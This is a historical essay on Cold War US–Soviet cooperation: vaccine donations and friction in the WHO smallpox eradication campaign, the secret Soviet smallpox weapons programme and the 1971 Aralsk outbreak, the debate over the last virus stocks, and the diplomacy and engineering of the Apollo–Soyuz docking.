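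Containment probably made the problem worse, because a single unvaccinated person next to an outbreak might keep it going, whereas a mass campaign can pass over a few people who refuse. The raids helped end outbreaks, but they also left resentment among villagers and health workers, and may have made people warier of later vaccination campaigns. The people who bore these harms all lived outside the United States and the Soviet Union.

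### Who gave what

The two countries gave very different things.

| | Soviet Union | United States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vaccine given directly to countries, 1958–79 | More than 1.4 billion doses | More than 190 million doses |
| Vaccine given through WHO, 1967–84 | More than 298 million doses | 2.4 million doses |
| Value of gifts through WHO's smallpox account, 1967–79 | $3.5 million, all in kind | $7.6 million, mostly cash |
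| Value of aid given directly to countries, 1967–79 | $5.3 million | $17.4 million |
| Share of WHO's regular budget in 1967 | About 14 percent | About 32 percent |

The United States also supplied more than 100 technical staff, according to *Smallpox Eradication*, a case study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, on how rivals can cooperate. Soviet specialists worked in the programme as well.

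The Soviet Union donated 1.7 billion doses of smallpox vaccine, roughly 80 percent of the little over two billion doses donated in total. It is often credited with more than 80 percent of the vaccine, for example in the National Library of Medicine's *Preventing Disease*, but its share of all the vaccine used must have been smaller because many countries also made their own. By 1971 laboratories in the affected regions were producing about 250 million doses a year.

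Much of the Soviet vaccine also seems to have arrived before the intensified campaign. WHO's *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980*, another chapter of the official history, notes that donors usually valued vaccine at $10 to $16 per thousand doses. At those prices, the $5.3 million of direct Soviet aid after 1967 would have bought 330 to 530 million doses, which leaves around 900 million or more for the years before. This rough estimate fits the size of the early shipments to India and strengthens Bhattacharya and Campani's case that work in the field continued during the lean years at WHO headquarters.

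Published figures for the cost of the campaign differ mainly because they count different things:

| Total, 1967–79 | What it counts |
| --- | --- |
| $64.6 million | Gifts in cash and in kind from governments, companies and charities |
| $67.0 million | The same, plus gifts from other United Nations bodies |
| $98.0 million | All international spending, including $33.6 million from WHO's regular budget |

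CSIS uses the first total and Manela uses the last. Adding WHO's $33.6 million to the $67.0 million gives $100.5 million rather than $98.0 million, mostly because by 1979 WHO's smallpox account had received $2.7 million more than it had spent. These totals exclude the affected countries' own spending, which the 1966 plan had put at more than two-thirds of the whole cost.

Sources put the American contribution at either $25 million or $32 million. The smaller figure is the total of American gifts recorded in WHO's accounts since 1967. The larger comes from CSIS, which does not break it down. It may include American aid from before 1967, which an earlier WHO report had counted, or part of the American dues to WHO. Manela writes that the $25 million went into the programme's account, but about $17 million of it was direct aid, mostly for the African programme.

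The Soviet contribution was larger than its official dollar value suggests. WHO's accounts put it at $8.8 million, little more than half of what Sweden gave. But in the early 1970s, industrialised countries spent $30 to $40 to make a thousand doses. At that price, all the vaccine the Soviet Union had given since 1958 would have been worth $50 to $70 million, at least twice the American contribution of $25 million. However, the campaign also needed cash for petrol and salaries. When the campaign in India ran into trouble in 1974 and needed cash, Sweden provided more than $9 million.

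### Handling the friction

The first dispute was over who should run the campaign. According to Henderson, Candau expected it to fail and wanted an American in charge so that the United States would share the blame. Manela also found that senior WHO officials pressed Washington to send Henderson. Bhattacharya and Campani note that Isao Arita, the Japanese doctor who later succeeded Henderson, remembered Candau differently, as someone who defended the programme before WHO's board in 1966. The Soviets objected to an American leader because they had proposed the campaign and thought a Russian should lead it.

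Henderson was therefore nervous about asking Venediktov for more vaccine at the Assembly of May 1967. By Henderson's account, Venediktov replied that the Soviets had "checked you out", had found an honest scientist who only wanted to eradicate smallpox, and would give their full support. Venediktov could not formally guarantee vaccine for more than a year at a time, but explained that once a quota was in the Soviet production plan, factories would probably keep meeting it. Henderson went to Moscow that July to discuss the programme, and also helped choose Soviet candidates for jobs in it. In public, he took care to credit the Soviet Union with the original idea.

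A more serious problem was that some Soviet vaccine did not work. Henderson raised this privately with Soviet officials, and they agreed on quality controls. In a confidential memorandum of October 1968, two months after the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia, he called relations with the Soviets "most satisfactory". He advised that problems should "not be openly discussed", since time and persistence would solve them.

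Other countries besides the Soviet Union were also producing substandard vaccine. In 1967 WHO surveyed vaccine from around the world and found that much of it, including some from industrialised countries, fell below international standards. WHO then required tests on all vaccine for the campaign, whether donated or locally produced, so Soviet officials could accept the tests without admitting that their vaccine was worse than anyone else's. But because the problem was kept secret, anyone who had received a weak batch before the correction might have gone on believing they were protected.

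The Moscow Research Institute for Viral Preparations and the CDC's laboratory in Atlanta also shared the advanced analysis of specimens from the field. Sandakhchiev, in *We'd Better Think Twice Before Eradicating All Smallpox Virus Stocks*, recalls that each side meanwhile suspected the other of turning such research into weapons. The Soviet Union was in fact secretly developing smallpox as a weapon.

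Soviet diplomats could help where Americans were unwelcome. Henderson told Voice of America (2009) that Somalia was hiding cases and that "we got our reports from the Russian embassy". Elsewhere, American and Soviet diplomats pressured health officials who were slow to cooperate.

Henderson later called a disagreement over a quotation "the only real failure" in the two countries' collaboration. Near the end of the campaign, a Swedish consultant encouraged the staff with a passage on the importance of the "final inch" of any task, from the novel *The First Circle* by the Soviet dissident Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn. The phrase became a slogan in the search for the last cases. Ivan Ladnyi, the Soviet co-author of the final report, insisted on leaving out both the quotation and Solzhenitsyn's name.

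Manela thinks Henderson made the relationship sound smoother than it was, and describes it as "more fraught and fragile". The 1968 memorandum supports this, because it told colleagues to keep quiet about problems. Still, the disputes Manela describes were small, and none of them stopped the vaccine supply. Henderson may have counted a problem as a failure only if the two sides could not fix it.

### How the campaign worked

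The United States and the Soviet Union mostly coordinated separate efforts rather than working together. American teams worked mainly in western and central Africa, while the Soviet Union sent vaccine directly to India, Afghanistan, Burma and other countries. Direct collaboration was mainly limited to WHO's small smallpox unit, some field teams and the exchange of laboratory results. Even the largest donations therefore required little contact between the two governments.

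Manela argues that the campaign also benefited from American and Soviet leaders' lack of interest in it. After approving it, the White House and the Kremlin largely left it to mid-level officials such as Henderson and Venediktov, who cared more about technical competence than ideology. The campaign was of little use for pressuring poorer countries, as Johnson had tried to do with food aid to India. Its low profile also let officials do things that more prominent programmes might not have allowed. David Sencer, the CDC's director, moved staff and money into Bangladesh on the grounds that this protected Americans, and hardly anyone questioned it.

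WHO's role is harder to judge. CSIS calls it the most critical factor, but supports this by quoting WHO's own history. WHO's leaders had neglected the programme for years, and its regional offices sometimes refused to release money that others needed. But WHO had powers that neither superpower could easily have claimed, such as testing both countries' vaccine and sending staff of many nationalities across borders.

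Local health workers did most of the work, not WHO or the superpowers. Henderson had nine staff in Geneva and never more than 150 international staff in the field, while Manela counts more than 150,000 health workers in all, most of them local. Bhattacharya has shown that India's government kept firm control of its own campaign. The countries fighting smallpox at home had their own reasons to get rid of it, and they would have had much less reason to accept a campaign that openly belonged to Washington or Moscow.

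WHO also received the credit, which Manela thinks neither superpower would have given to the other. Sabin and the Soviet press had quarrelled over who created the polio vaccine, but with smallpox both governments could praise WHO.

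## The Soviet smallpox weapon

While Soviet factories were making most of the vaccine donated to poorer countries, a Soviet military institute was trying to turn the smallpox virus into a weapon. American officials had suspicions, but *The 1971 Smallpox Epidemic in Aralsk, Kazakhstan* (Tucker and Zilinskas, 2002) reviewed American intelligence assessments from the 1950s to the 1970s and found no firm evidence in them that the Soviet Union had any offensive biological weapons programme. Western governments apparently first heard of the smallpox work in 1989, twelve years after the last natural case.

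### Where the evidence comes from

Vladimir Pasechnik, a defector, told British intelligence about the Soviet biological weapons programme. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the programme, defected to the United States in 1992, and some scientists who stayed in Russia later wrote memoirs. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who wrote a history of the programme, learned far more from interviews than from declassified records, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. The Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, made the clearest official admission in April 1992, when he acknowledged that the programme had continued for some 20 years in breach of a treaty.

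This testimony is weakest on the origins of the smallpox weapon. As Zilinskas pointed out, the insiders described only the ostensibly civilian part of the programme, while the Defence Ministry ran the larger part in strict secrecy. Alibek worked for Biopreparat, the civilian organisation, which dates from 1974. The smallpox work began earlier, in the military part of the programme, so his account of how it started must be largely second-hand.

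The Soviet biological weapons programme began in about 1928. In 1954 the Defence Ministry, worried about American biological weapons, took over an institute in Zagorsk, a town near Moscow. Its scientists at first looked for better ways to immunise people against smallpox. According to Alibek, they received orders in the 1960s to develop weapons from viruses, including smallpox. Tucker and Zilinskas write that the military was definitely doing this by the 1960s and may have started in the 1950s. The main test site was Vozrozhdeniye Island in the Aral Sea, in Soviet Central Asia.

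Later accounts, also largely from Alibek, identify the weapon's strain as India-1967, named for where and when it was collected. If they are right, the virus may have reached the military through medical work, since Soviet doctors had close ties with India's eradication campaign at the time. The Zagorsk institute reportedly also obtained microbes through international exchange programmes. But the route from an Indian patient to a military laboratory rests on testimony. In 2002, American researchers still did not know which strain the military had tested on the island.

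### The outbreak at Aralsk

In September 1971 doctors in Aralsk, a port of about 50,000 people on the northern shore of the Aral Sea, recognised smallpox in two patients. The Soviet Union had reported no cases for ten years. Investigators eventually counted ten cases. A 23-year-old woman and two infants died. The first to fall ill was a 24-year-old fisheries scientist who had come home on 11 August from a voyage on the research ship *Lev Berg*. She infected her nine-year-old brother, whose rash a doctor mistook for hives.

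Health workers vaccinated nearly the whole city in less than two weeks, isolated hundreds of people and stopped almost all transport. The government did not tell WHO, although an international agreement required it to. A laboratory in Moscow had helped confirm the diagnosis. It was probably the Research Institute for Viral Preparations, which was analysing specimens for WHO's campaign.

The outbreak became widely known only after a Kazakh scientist, Bakyt Atshabar, gave the secret medical report to American researchers in 2001. The report is detailed, but it shows only that there was an outbreak. It proposes that the fisheries scientist caught smallpox ashore in one of three ports, or that traders brought it from Afghanistan, where the disease was still common.

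Alan Zelicoff, an American physician, proposed a weapons test instead, in an analysis that Tucker and Zilinskas published alongside the report. Zelicoff telephoned the fisheries scientist in May 2002. She said that only the men could leave the ship and that she had never gone ashore. She also said that she fell ill on 11 or 12 August, after getting home, rather than on 6 August, the date given in the report. Smallpox symptoms usually appear 11 to 15 days after infection, which would mean she was infected around 30 July, when the ship was probably south of the island and the wind usually blew from the north.

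Pyotr Burgasov, a Soviet general who had once been the country's chief sanitary physician, had already given much the same account to the newspaper *Moscow News* in November 2001. He said that the military had tested smallpox on the island, that a ship had come too close, and that a laboratory technician on deck was infected and carried the disease to Aralsk. Burgasov said he informed Yuri Andropov, the head of the KGB, who ordered him not to mention it again.

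Burgasov was a flawed witness. He claimed that everyone infected had died, but seven of the ten recovered. RFE/RL, the American-funded broadcaster, noted that he gave no year for the test. He had also spread a false story about the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk, blaming bad meat when the cause was an accident at a military laboratory. Unlike the anthrax story, which protected the Soviet military, his account of the smallpox test incriminated it.

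The dates are less decisive than Zelicoff suggests. Counting back 11 to 15 days from 11 August gives 27 to 31 July, and the ship called at two ports, on 29 and 31 July, so the dates fit an infection ashore as well as they fit a test. The case against the ports therefore depends on the patient's memory, after 31 years, of having stayed on board. Infection ashore is possible even with the official onset date of 6 August, which is eight days after the first of those stops and within WHO's incubation period of 7 to 17 days. A better argument against the ports is that there is no record of smallpox in any of them, though a government that hid the cases in Aralsk could have hidden others.

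Zelicoff also suspected that the strain was unusually dangerous and could perhaps partly overcome the vaccine. Three of the ten patients had the rare haemorrhagic form of the disease, compared with about 2 percent in a large Indian study, and seven of the ten had been vaccinated. But ten cases are too few to show much, and the outcomes suggest that the vaccine worked, since all seven vaccinated patients survived and all three unvaccinated patients died.

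A weapons test is still the most likely explanation, mainly because Burgasov was in a position to know and had no obvious reason to invent one. But no record of the test has become public, and the statisticians Rigdon and Fricker are right to call the evidence circumstantial.

### The convention and the programme's growth

In 1971 it was still legal to develop such a weapon. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned using biological weapons in war, but not developing or storing them. President Nixon ended the American offensive programme in November 1969, and Britain proposed a treaty to ban biological weapons altogether. According to Leitenberg, in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, the Soviet Union opposed the proposal at first, dropped its opposition in 1971, and then settled the final wording with the United States.

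The two governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention on 10 April 1972, about six weeks before the Moscow summit that produced the first of the détente science agreements. The convention came into force in March 1975. It allows members to keep microbes only in types and quantities that suit protective or other peaceful purposes, but it has no effective means of checking whether they comply.

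Shortly after agreeing to sign the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet leadership ordered a large expansion of its biological weapons programme. The Defence Ministry set up a new directorate to run its own institutes. Biopreparat, which officially made medicines, provided cover for a second network of some 40 facilities, including Vector, a virology centre in Siberia. By the late 1980s about 60,000 people worked in the whole programme, which covered many diseases besides smallpox. Gorbachev began to scale it back towards the end of the decade, and Yeltsin ordered it closed in 1992.

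Soviet leaders may have believed that the Americans were cheating too. In the late 1960s the US government ran a deception campaign to make Moscow think the US had a secret biological weapons programme. Leitenberg and Zilinskas call this "a horrendous mistake", according to the Federation of American Scientists, because it may have strengthened an existing Soviet belief that the Americans had never really stopped. The campaign might help explain the decision to expand the Soviet programme, but that programme had already existed for about 40 years.

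### Why eradication made the virus more dangerous

A smallpox weapon would have been much less useful in 1958 than after eradication, because many people in the likely target countries were still immune. Eradication allowed countries to stop vaccinating, which had been one of Zhdanov's main arguments for it. Immunity then faded in people who had been vaccinated, and children born afterwards never had any.

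An outbreak that would die out among mostly immune people could therefore grow quickly. By 2000 most people in the world were susceptible, according to *From Russia, without love* (2000). Vaccine was also scarce, since few countries had a reason to keep making it. The same changes made the weapon more dangerous to the Soviet Union itself, because an epidemic could have spread back there.

Alibek claimed in a memoir that the Kremlin saw eradication as a military opportunity. This may be true of the 1980s, but it cannot explain why work on the weapon began. If the military started in the 1960s, it did so when eradication was still far from certain and Soviet delegates were voting against a bigger WHO budget for it.

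### Did the health work help the weapons work?

Some evidence suggests that the Soviet smallpox weapons programme was connected to the country's public health work. If the story of the India-1967 strain is true, the military used a virus that it may have obtained through medical contacts. The weapons programme and the health service also shared senior people. Yefim Smirnov, the general who ran the military directorate until 1985, had been Stalin's health minister. Burgasov was responsible for public health and, by his own account, helped to keep a smallpox outbreak secret while the international eradication campaign was trying to find every case. Some facilities in the weapons programme belonged to the Health Ministry.

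Even Viktor Zhdanov, who proposed eradication in 1958, may have been involved in the weapons programme. He later chaired an interagency council on molecular biology and genetics, which Igor Domaradskij, a microbiologist in the programme, described in his memoirs as one of the bodies that directed the work. But the council dates from the 1970s, so his role there is weak evidence of his motives in 1958, when the Soviet Union had good reason to want an end to imported smallpox.

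There is also good evidence that the two efforts were mostly separate. The weapons programme was 30 years old when Zhdanov made his proposal. The military did not need WHO to get the virus, because travellers had kept bringing smallpox into the Soviet Union. Making vaccine did not teach anyone how to make the weapon either, because the vaccine contains vaccinia, a different and much milder virus. Donald Henderson, who ran WHO's campaign and had more reason than most to feel betrayed, described the weapons work in *From Russia, without love* as "another, secret component" of Soviet activity, but still credited the Soviet Union with championing eradication.

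The exchange of vaccine, specimens and staff probably gave the weapons programme little that it could not have obtained elsewhere, with the possible exception of one strain. The campaign made the weapon more dangerous mainly by eradicating smallpox, and would have done so even if the Soviet Union had contributed nothing. American health officials therefore had little to gain from guarding their smallpox research more closely. Better intelligence might have helped, but it could also have ended the cooperation, which survived partly because almost nobody outside the Soviet Union knew about the weapons programme.

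### The last two stocks

After eradication, laboratories around the world destroyed their samples of the virus or handed them over. Only two official stocks remain, one at the CDC in Atlanta and the other in Russia at Vector, the former Biopreparat centre. Vector took over the Russian stock from the Moscow institute that had worked with WHO.

Member states have postponed the destruction of these stocks for almost three decades.

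| World Health Assembly | Decision |
| --- | --- |
| 1996 | Destroy the stocks in June 1999 |
| 1999 | Keep them for research until 2002 at the latest |
| 2002 | Allow research to continue beyond that date |
| 2007 | Have WHO inspect both laboratories every two years |
| 2016 | Review the need for live virus in light of synthetic biology |
| 2024 | Keep the stocks, and review the matter by 2029 |

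Henderson wanted the virus destroyed. Manufacturers do not need it to make vaccine, and he called the belief in its research value "pure wishful thinking". Many countries without a stock agreed. According to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn, the European Union, Canada and China supported another delay at the Assembly in 2011, but about 20 countries, including Iran, Malaysia and Thailand, demanded immediate destruction. In 2014 scientists led by Inger Damon of the CDC, which holds the American stock, argued for keeping the virus because important research was unfinished, according to Grant, in *Researchers*.

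Some of that research has since produced results, which weakens Henderson's case. The United States approved the antiviral drug tecovirimat for smallpox in 2018, and Russia approved another, NIOCH-14, in 2022. According to WHO, member states noted in 2024 that work on the virus had also helped against mpox, a related disease then spreading in Africa. The committee that advises WHO on the stocks agreed by consensus that they should be kept, according to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*.

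Destruction would also be less final than it seemed in 1996. Synthetic biology has made it possible to recreate the virus from public information, as WHO (2019) acknowledged. Undeclared samples may also exist. In 2014 forgotten vials turned up in an American government laboratory, and nobody outside Russia can say what its military institutes kept. Sandakhchiev argued that destroying civilian stocks would not settle doubts about secret military work. As director of Vector, he had an interest in keeping the virus, but he was right about this.

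WHO inspectors visited Vector in November 2025 and the CDC in April and May 2026, according to WHO's *Biosafety inspection reports*. WHO (2026) reported that the inspectors found nothing at the CDC that needed immediate correction. Their mandate covers the two declared stocks, but not the military institute at Zagorsk, now Sergiyev Posad, where the Soviet weapon began.

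## Apollo–Soyuz

On 17 July 1975 an American Apollo spacecraft docked with a Soviet Soyuz in orbit, and their crews spent much of the next two days visiting each other. In the smallpox campaign the two countries had mostly worked separately, with WHO as a neutral intermediary. The joint flight had no intermediary, so American and Soviet engineers had to agree directly on the exact shape and strength of the parts that locked together. The engineers also had military secrets to protect, since the rocket that launched Soyuz came from the same family as the first Soviet intercontinental missile.

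### From the first talks to the 1972 agreement

NASA and the Soviet Academy of Sciences had cooperated only on small projects, and President Kennedy's 1963 proposal for a joint flight to the Moon had come to nothing. After American astronauts landed on the Moon in July 1969, NASA's head, Thomas Paine, tried again. According to *The Partnership* (Ezell and Ezell, 1978), Paine thought the United States could now offer to cooperate without risking its lead, while the Soviets might welcome a chance to look like equals. The Soviets had ignored or declined most earlier offers, but in December 1969 Mstislav Keldysh, the Academy's president, sent an encouraging reply, and in May 1970 the Communist Party's Central Committee approved talks.

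Ezell and Ezell know the American side very well. They wrote under contract to NASA, received copies of the project's mail and followed the engineers around with tape recorders. Soviet officials politely declined to discuss history with them.

In October 1970 Robert Gilruth, who ran NASA's Manned Spacecraft Center in Houston, took a small group to Moscow. American diplomats and intelligence officers had warned them that the Soviets would talk at length and then "break our hearts" by refusing to cooperate. On the first full day, the Soviets let the Americans climb into the simulators where cosmonauts trained to fly Soyuz. The two sides then explained to each other how their spacecraft met in orbit and docked. Konstantin Feoktistov, a cosmonaut who had designed much of Soyuz, already had a draft plan for working together. Glynn Lunney, one of Gilruth's flight controllers, estimated that it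 was 98 percent of what they signed on 28 October. Under the plan, three working groups would look for ways to make future spacecraft compatible.

Gilruth's engineers soon wanted a specific mission that used existing spacecraft. George Low, who was running NASA after Paine left, raised this in Moscow in January 1971, when relations were strained. Two Soviet Jews were appealing death sentences in a hijacking case, and the militant Jewish Defense League was bombing Soviet offices in the United States. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's foreign policy adviser, still gave Low a free hand: "As long as you stick to space, do anything you want to do." Low and Keldysh agreed to exchange weather data, lunar samples and results from space medicine. In private, Low also suggested that an Apollo dock with a Soyuz.

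NASA's first design was about as cheap as possible. An adapter in Soyuz's docking cone would let it dock with Apollo's existing equipment. When a Soviet delegation visited Houston in June 1971, its leader, Boris Petrov, rejected this because it would be no use to later spacecraft and would look like a stunt. He wanted a universal docking system, which the two countries could test by docking an Apollo with Salyut, the first Soviet space station, or a Soyuz with Skylab, the planned American one. Three cosmonauts were aboard Salyut at the time. Five days after the meeting ended, they died on their way home when their cabin lost its air. The talks continued, though Lunney was still asking for details of the accident two years later.

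For the next ten months the engineers planned to dock an Apollo with a Salyut. Then, in April 1972, Soviet officials told Low that they wanted to use a Soyuz instead. Salyut had only one docking port, which its crew's ferry needed, and adding a second would be too difficult and expensive. The change came late, but NASA could accept it fairly easily because the new docking system would work on either Soviet craft.

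Nixon and the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, signed the space agreement in Moscow on 24 May 1972, with a test flight planned for 1975. Unlike most of the détente agreements, this one followed 19 months of technical talks between engineers, and both sides were already confident they could build the equipment in time.

### Rescue, détente and prestige

The official reason for the project was rescue. The two governments wrote in their agreement that compatible docking systems would "enhance the safety of manned flights in space", since a crew stranded in orbit might transfer to the other country's craft. NASA's *Apollo Soyuz, mission evaluation report* (1975) lists the main purposes as testing a docking system that could become an international standard and showing that crews could transfer between craft, with scientific experiments as a secondary purpose.

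NASA planners had doubts about the rescue argument. In August 1970 Leroy Roberts of the Office of Manned Space Flight studied the question for twelve days and found that only an Apollo rescuing a Soyuz crew was at all realistic. Soyuz had little room for three extra people and usually flew in different orbits from Apollo. Even an Apollo rescue would need a spacecraft and a rocket standing ready for each Soviet launch, so Moscow would have to share its flight schedule well in advance. An Apollo kept ready could also rescue American crews, so NASA would not need a Soyuz. Roberts thought rescue would make more sense once reusable craft such as the Space Shuttle were available. The system would not have helped the crew of Apollo 13 either, because their oxygen tank had burst that April on the way to the Moon, far beyond the reach of any craft in Earth orbit.

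Détente is a better explanation, because a handshake in orbit would be a far clearer sign of better relations to a television audience than an exchange of soil samples. The rescue argument was still useful because it gave the engineers a technical goal and both governments a reason for the flight that few people could object to.

The mission was also a way to compete. As long as the Soviet Union seemed to be ahead in space, a partnership of equals would have benefited mainly the Americans. After the Moon landing, the Soviets stood to gain more. By 1970 Soviet officials also had to worry about seeming uncooperative, because Paine was telling newspapers that NASA had tried to start discussions 27 times in ten years. Files in Moscow show that the Academy had two such articles translated early that year, shortly before the Central Committee approved talks. The timing is only weak evidence that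 the articles mattered, since Keldysh had sent his encouraging letter before either appeared. A 1975 Soviet report is clearer evidence of a competitive motive, since it listed the country's increased prestige as a leading scientific nation first among the mission's benefits.

Both space programmes were also competing for money at home. NASA's budget had been falling since 1967, and the CIA estimated in 1969 that the growth of Soviet space spending had been slowing since 1965. A joint flight might win back some public interest. Staying out was also risky for Moscow, because NASA was inviting Western Europe, Canada, Japan and Australia to join its future projects.

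The Americans wanted information too. In June 1972 Low told a Senate committee that the project would show how far the Soviets were willing to relax their secrecy. Keldysh understood this. After a visit to the United States that December, he told colleagues that the Americans were afraid of new Soviet surprises in space.

Motives like these could sustain a project even though neither side had become much less suspicious of the other. Once the two governments had announced the flight, whichever pulled out would have looked uncooperative. But prestige is a better reason for a single spectacular flight than for keeping rescue craft ready year after year, which would have been expensive and hardly noticed.

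### One ring, two machines

In 1970 each country docked its spacecraft by pushing a probe on one craft into a cone on the other. Two craft with probes could not dock, and neither country's equipment fitted the other's. At the first Moscow talks, Caldwell Johnson, a designer from Houston, proposed that both craft carry the same kind of ring, with guides like thick fingers that slid between those of the other ring. Any craft with the ring could then dock with any other. Engineers call this design "androgynous". NASA had turned down versions of it in 1963 and 1967 because its existing equipment worked well enough, but a foreign partner gave it a reason to change.

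The ring was an *interface*, the part of two systems that must match for them to work together, while the rest can stay private. Swan's *Apollo-Soyuz Test Project Docking System* describes how the two countries designed it, from the point of view of Rockwell, the American contractor. Engineers from both countries wrote the dimensions, loads and other requirements of each shared part in a document in English and Russian, using metric units. A representative of each side checked the technical content and the translation. Each country then designed and built its own equipment to this specification, and the two machines turned out very different. For example, the Americans used six hydraulic cylinders to absorb the shock of contact, while the Soviets used an electromechanical system.

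Either craft could take the active role. A docking went like this:

1. The active craft extended its guide ring, while the passive craft kept its own ring pulled in.
2. The guides lined the two craft up, and three latches on the active ring caught hold of the passive craft. The shock absorbers took up the impact.
3. The active craft pulled its ring back until the two main structures met, with pins and sockets to align them.
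4. Eight hooks on the active craft locked onto eight on the passive one and squeezed the seals together, so that the tunnel between the craft could hold air.

Normally the active craft also did the undocking, but in an emergency either craft could release itself. This was sensible engineering in any case, and between rivals it also meant that neither crew needed the other country's equipment or permission to leave.

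The testing followed the same division. The two countries jointly tested anything that affected the interface, and each tested the rest alone, including whether its equipment would survive a launch. They began with two-fifths scale models in Moscow and tested the seals in California. In the last three months of 1973, they ran 236 simulated dockings in Houston with full-size equipment under the worst conditions they expected. Before the flight, engineers in Moscow checked each country's flight unit against the other country's flight unit and backup.

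The weakness of this approach was that each side had to trust what it could not inspect. NASA could measure whether the Soviet latches fitted and test them at high and low temperatures, but it could not judge the reliability of Soyuz's engines and parachutes in the same way. By 1975 this was one of the main complaints of the mission's critics.

### Two kinds of air

The crews also breathed different air. Soyuz normally kept its cabin at about sea-level pressure, 760 millimetres of mercury, with a mixture of nitrogen and oxygen much like ordinary air. Apollo used almost pure oxygen at 258 millimetres. This was enough to breathe because oxygen makes up only 21 percent of ordinary air and so provides about 160 of the 760 millimetres.

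Going from Apollo to Soyuz was fairly easy on the body, but going the other way was dangerous. At higher pressure, more nitrogen dissolves in the blood and tissues. If the pressure then falls quickly, the nitrogen forms bubbles, like the gas in a fizzy drink when someone opens the bottle. This is decompression sickness, or "the bends", which can cause severe pain, paralysis or death.

The usual precaution is to breathe pure oxygen beforehand until much of the nitrogen has left the body. On Soyuz, the extra oxygen would have leaked into the cabin and made a fire more likely. NASA took this risk very seriously because three astronauts had died in January 1967 when fire broke out in an Apollo cabin full of oxygen during a ground test. Its engineers started work on a portable breathing unit that would keep the oxygen out of the cabin.

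Apollo's structure could not withstand a pressure above 414 millimetres of mercury, which ruled out a compromise midway between the two spacecraft's normal cabin pressures. The table shows the effects of each choice of Soyuz pressure. The last column gives the share of oxygen Soyuz's air would need to match the oxygen pressure of ordinary air, 160 millimetres.

| Soyuz pressure | Fall in pressure on the way to Apollo | Oxygen share in Soyuz |
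| --- | --- | --- |
| 760 mm (normal) | To about a third (760 to 258) | 21 percent |
| 520 mm (the choice for the flight) | To about half (520 to 258) | 31 percent |
| 414 mm (Apollo's limit) | None, if Apollo also went up to 414 | 39 percent |

At 414 millimetres nobody would have got the bends, but both countries would have had to make large changes to their spacecraft, and the Soyuz cabin would have burned more easily. The Soviets agreed to lower Soyuz to about 520 millimetres for the mission. The physiologist John Scott Haldane had found in the early twentieth century that divers could usually tolerate a halving of the pressure, and a drop from 520 to 258 is almost exactly half. The crews could therefore move between the craft without first breathing oxygen for a long time. The cosmonauts also spent time at the lower pressure before the docking, which let some nitrogen leave their bodies.

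They still needed somewhere to change pressure. The Americans built a docking module, a cylinder about three metres long that served as an airlock. It was launched in the space that had held the lunar lander on the Moon flights. In orbit, Apollo turned round, docked with it and pulled it free. One end had the old Apollo docking equipment and the other had the new ring. To visit Soyuz, astronauts entered the module, closed the hatch behind them, raised the pressure to match that of Soyuz and opened the hatch on the Soviet side. They reversed the process to return to Apollo.

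The module also held equipment that NASA would otherwise have had to fit into one of the two craft. It cost the Americans more than a simple adapter would have, and NASA's managers were at first reluctant to pay for it. But with the module, neither country had to rebuild its cabin to suit the other, and the Soviets did not have to let American engineers redesign Soyuz.

### How the project was organised

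Lunney became the American technical director, and his Soviet counterpart was Konstantin Bushuyev. In July 1972 their teams finished the three documents that governed the work. *Working with the “Enemy”* (Fewer, Ma and Coraiola, 2025) quotes Bushuyev's nickname for the documents, the "three whales", presumably after the old Russian belief that the Earth rests on whales. The Organizational Plan set out how the two sides would deal with each other. The Technical Proposals described the equipment and the problems still to solve, and grew as the work went on. The Schedule Plan gave dates for every stage, with separate timetables for items such as the docking mechanism.

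By then there were five specialist working groups, for flight planning, guidance, the docking mechanism, communications, and life support. They met for one to three weeks at a time, alternating between the two countries. All letters went through the technical directors. Anyone who wanted an extra meeting had to request it in writing four weeks ahead, giving the agenda, the place and the names of those attending. The two sides exchanged technical data on dates agreed in advance.

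These rules made the work slower but predictable. Neither side could easily seek extra information, because a request outside the plan stood out. Security officials knew in advance what their people would hand over and had time to object. The system was also a great improvement on early 1971, when an exchange of letters through embassies could take most of two months.

The two countries exchanged and reviewed data on the Apollo and Soyuz spacecraft, but none on the rockets that launched them. Rockets were the obvious dual-use technology, and neither country needed to understand the other's to dock in orbit. NASA also learned to offer data on its own systems before asking for the Soviet equivalent. This did not always work, because the Soviets sometimes refused American data when accepting it would have obliged them to reciprocate.

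Christopher Kraft, who succeeded Gilruth in Houston, estimated that only about a hundred Americans and no more than two hundred Soviets ever met their counterparts. Those who did assumed that someone was listening. American astronauts staying near Moscow complained among themselves that they had no pool table, and one soon appeared in their common room. At a press conference in 1973, an astronaut moved his chair and dislodged a hidden microphone. At Rockwell's plant in California, security men followed Vladimir Syromyatnikov, who designed the Soviet docking system, even to the bathroom.

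### What the informal meetings did

Fewer and colleagues, who study management, wanted to know how people could work together under such conditions. They used 201 sources, including 133 oral histories (120 from NASA's collection and 13 from people in the Soviet programme), as well as minutes, contracts, memoirs and press articles. They call the scheduled meetings that governments watched "supervised space", and the dinners, parties and trips that people arranged for themselves "free space". Their main finding is that people solved problems in the informal meetings that they could not solve in the official ones, and then brought the solutions back to work.

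The clearest example is how the crews came to speak each other's language. At a party in Moscow, Thomas Stafford, who would command the Apollo, was struggling to talk to Anatoly Filipchenko, a backup cosmonaut. They found they understood each other better when Stafford spoke Russian and Filipchenko spoke English, because people speak a foreign language slowly and clearly. They tried this at the negotiating table the next day, and the crews later did it in orbit.

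A more serious problem arose in August 1974, when Soyuz 15 failed to dock with a Soviet space station. Moscow claimed that the spacecraft had only been practising its approach. Stafford knew that American intelligence might contradict this. Over whisky in his suite, he told Vladimir Shatalov, the general in charge of cosmonaut training, that the joint mission would be over if the truth leaked through Congress. Soon afterwards Bushuyev announced that there had been a malfunction. When a Soyuz launch failed in April 1975, the Soviets disclosed it straight away.

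Stafford also wanted to see the real Soyuz at the Baikonur launch site, which was closed to foreigners. Alexei Leonov, the Soviet commander, said it was impossible. Stafford replied that he would not fly unless he saw it. Shatalov and other Soviets, who had recently seen the American launch site in Florida, pressed their superiors until they allowed the visit.

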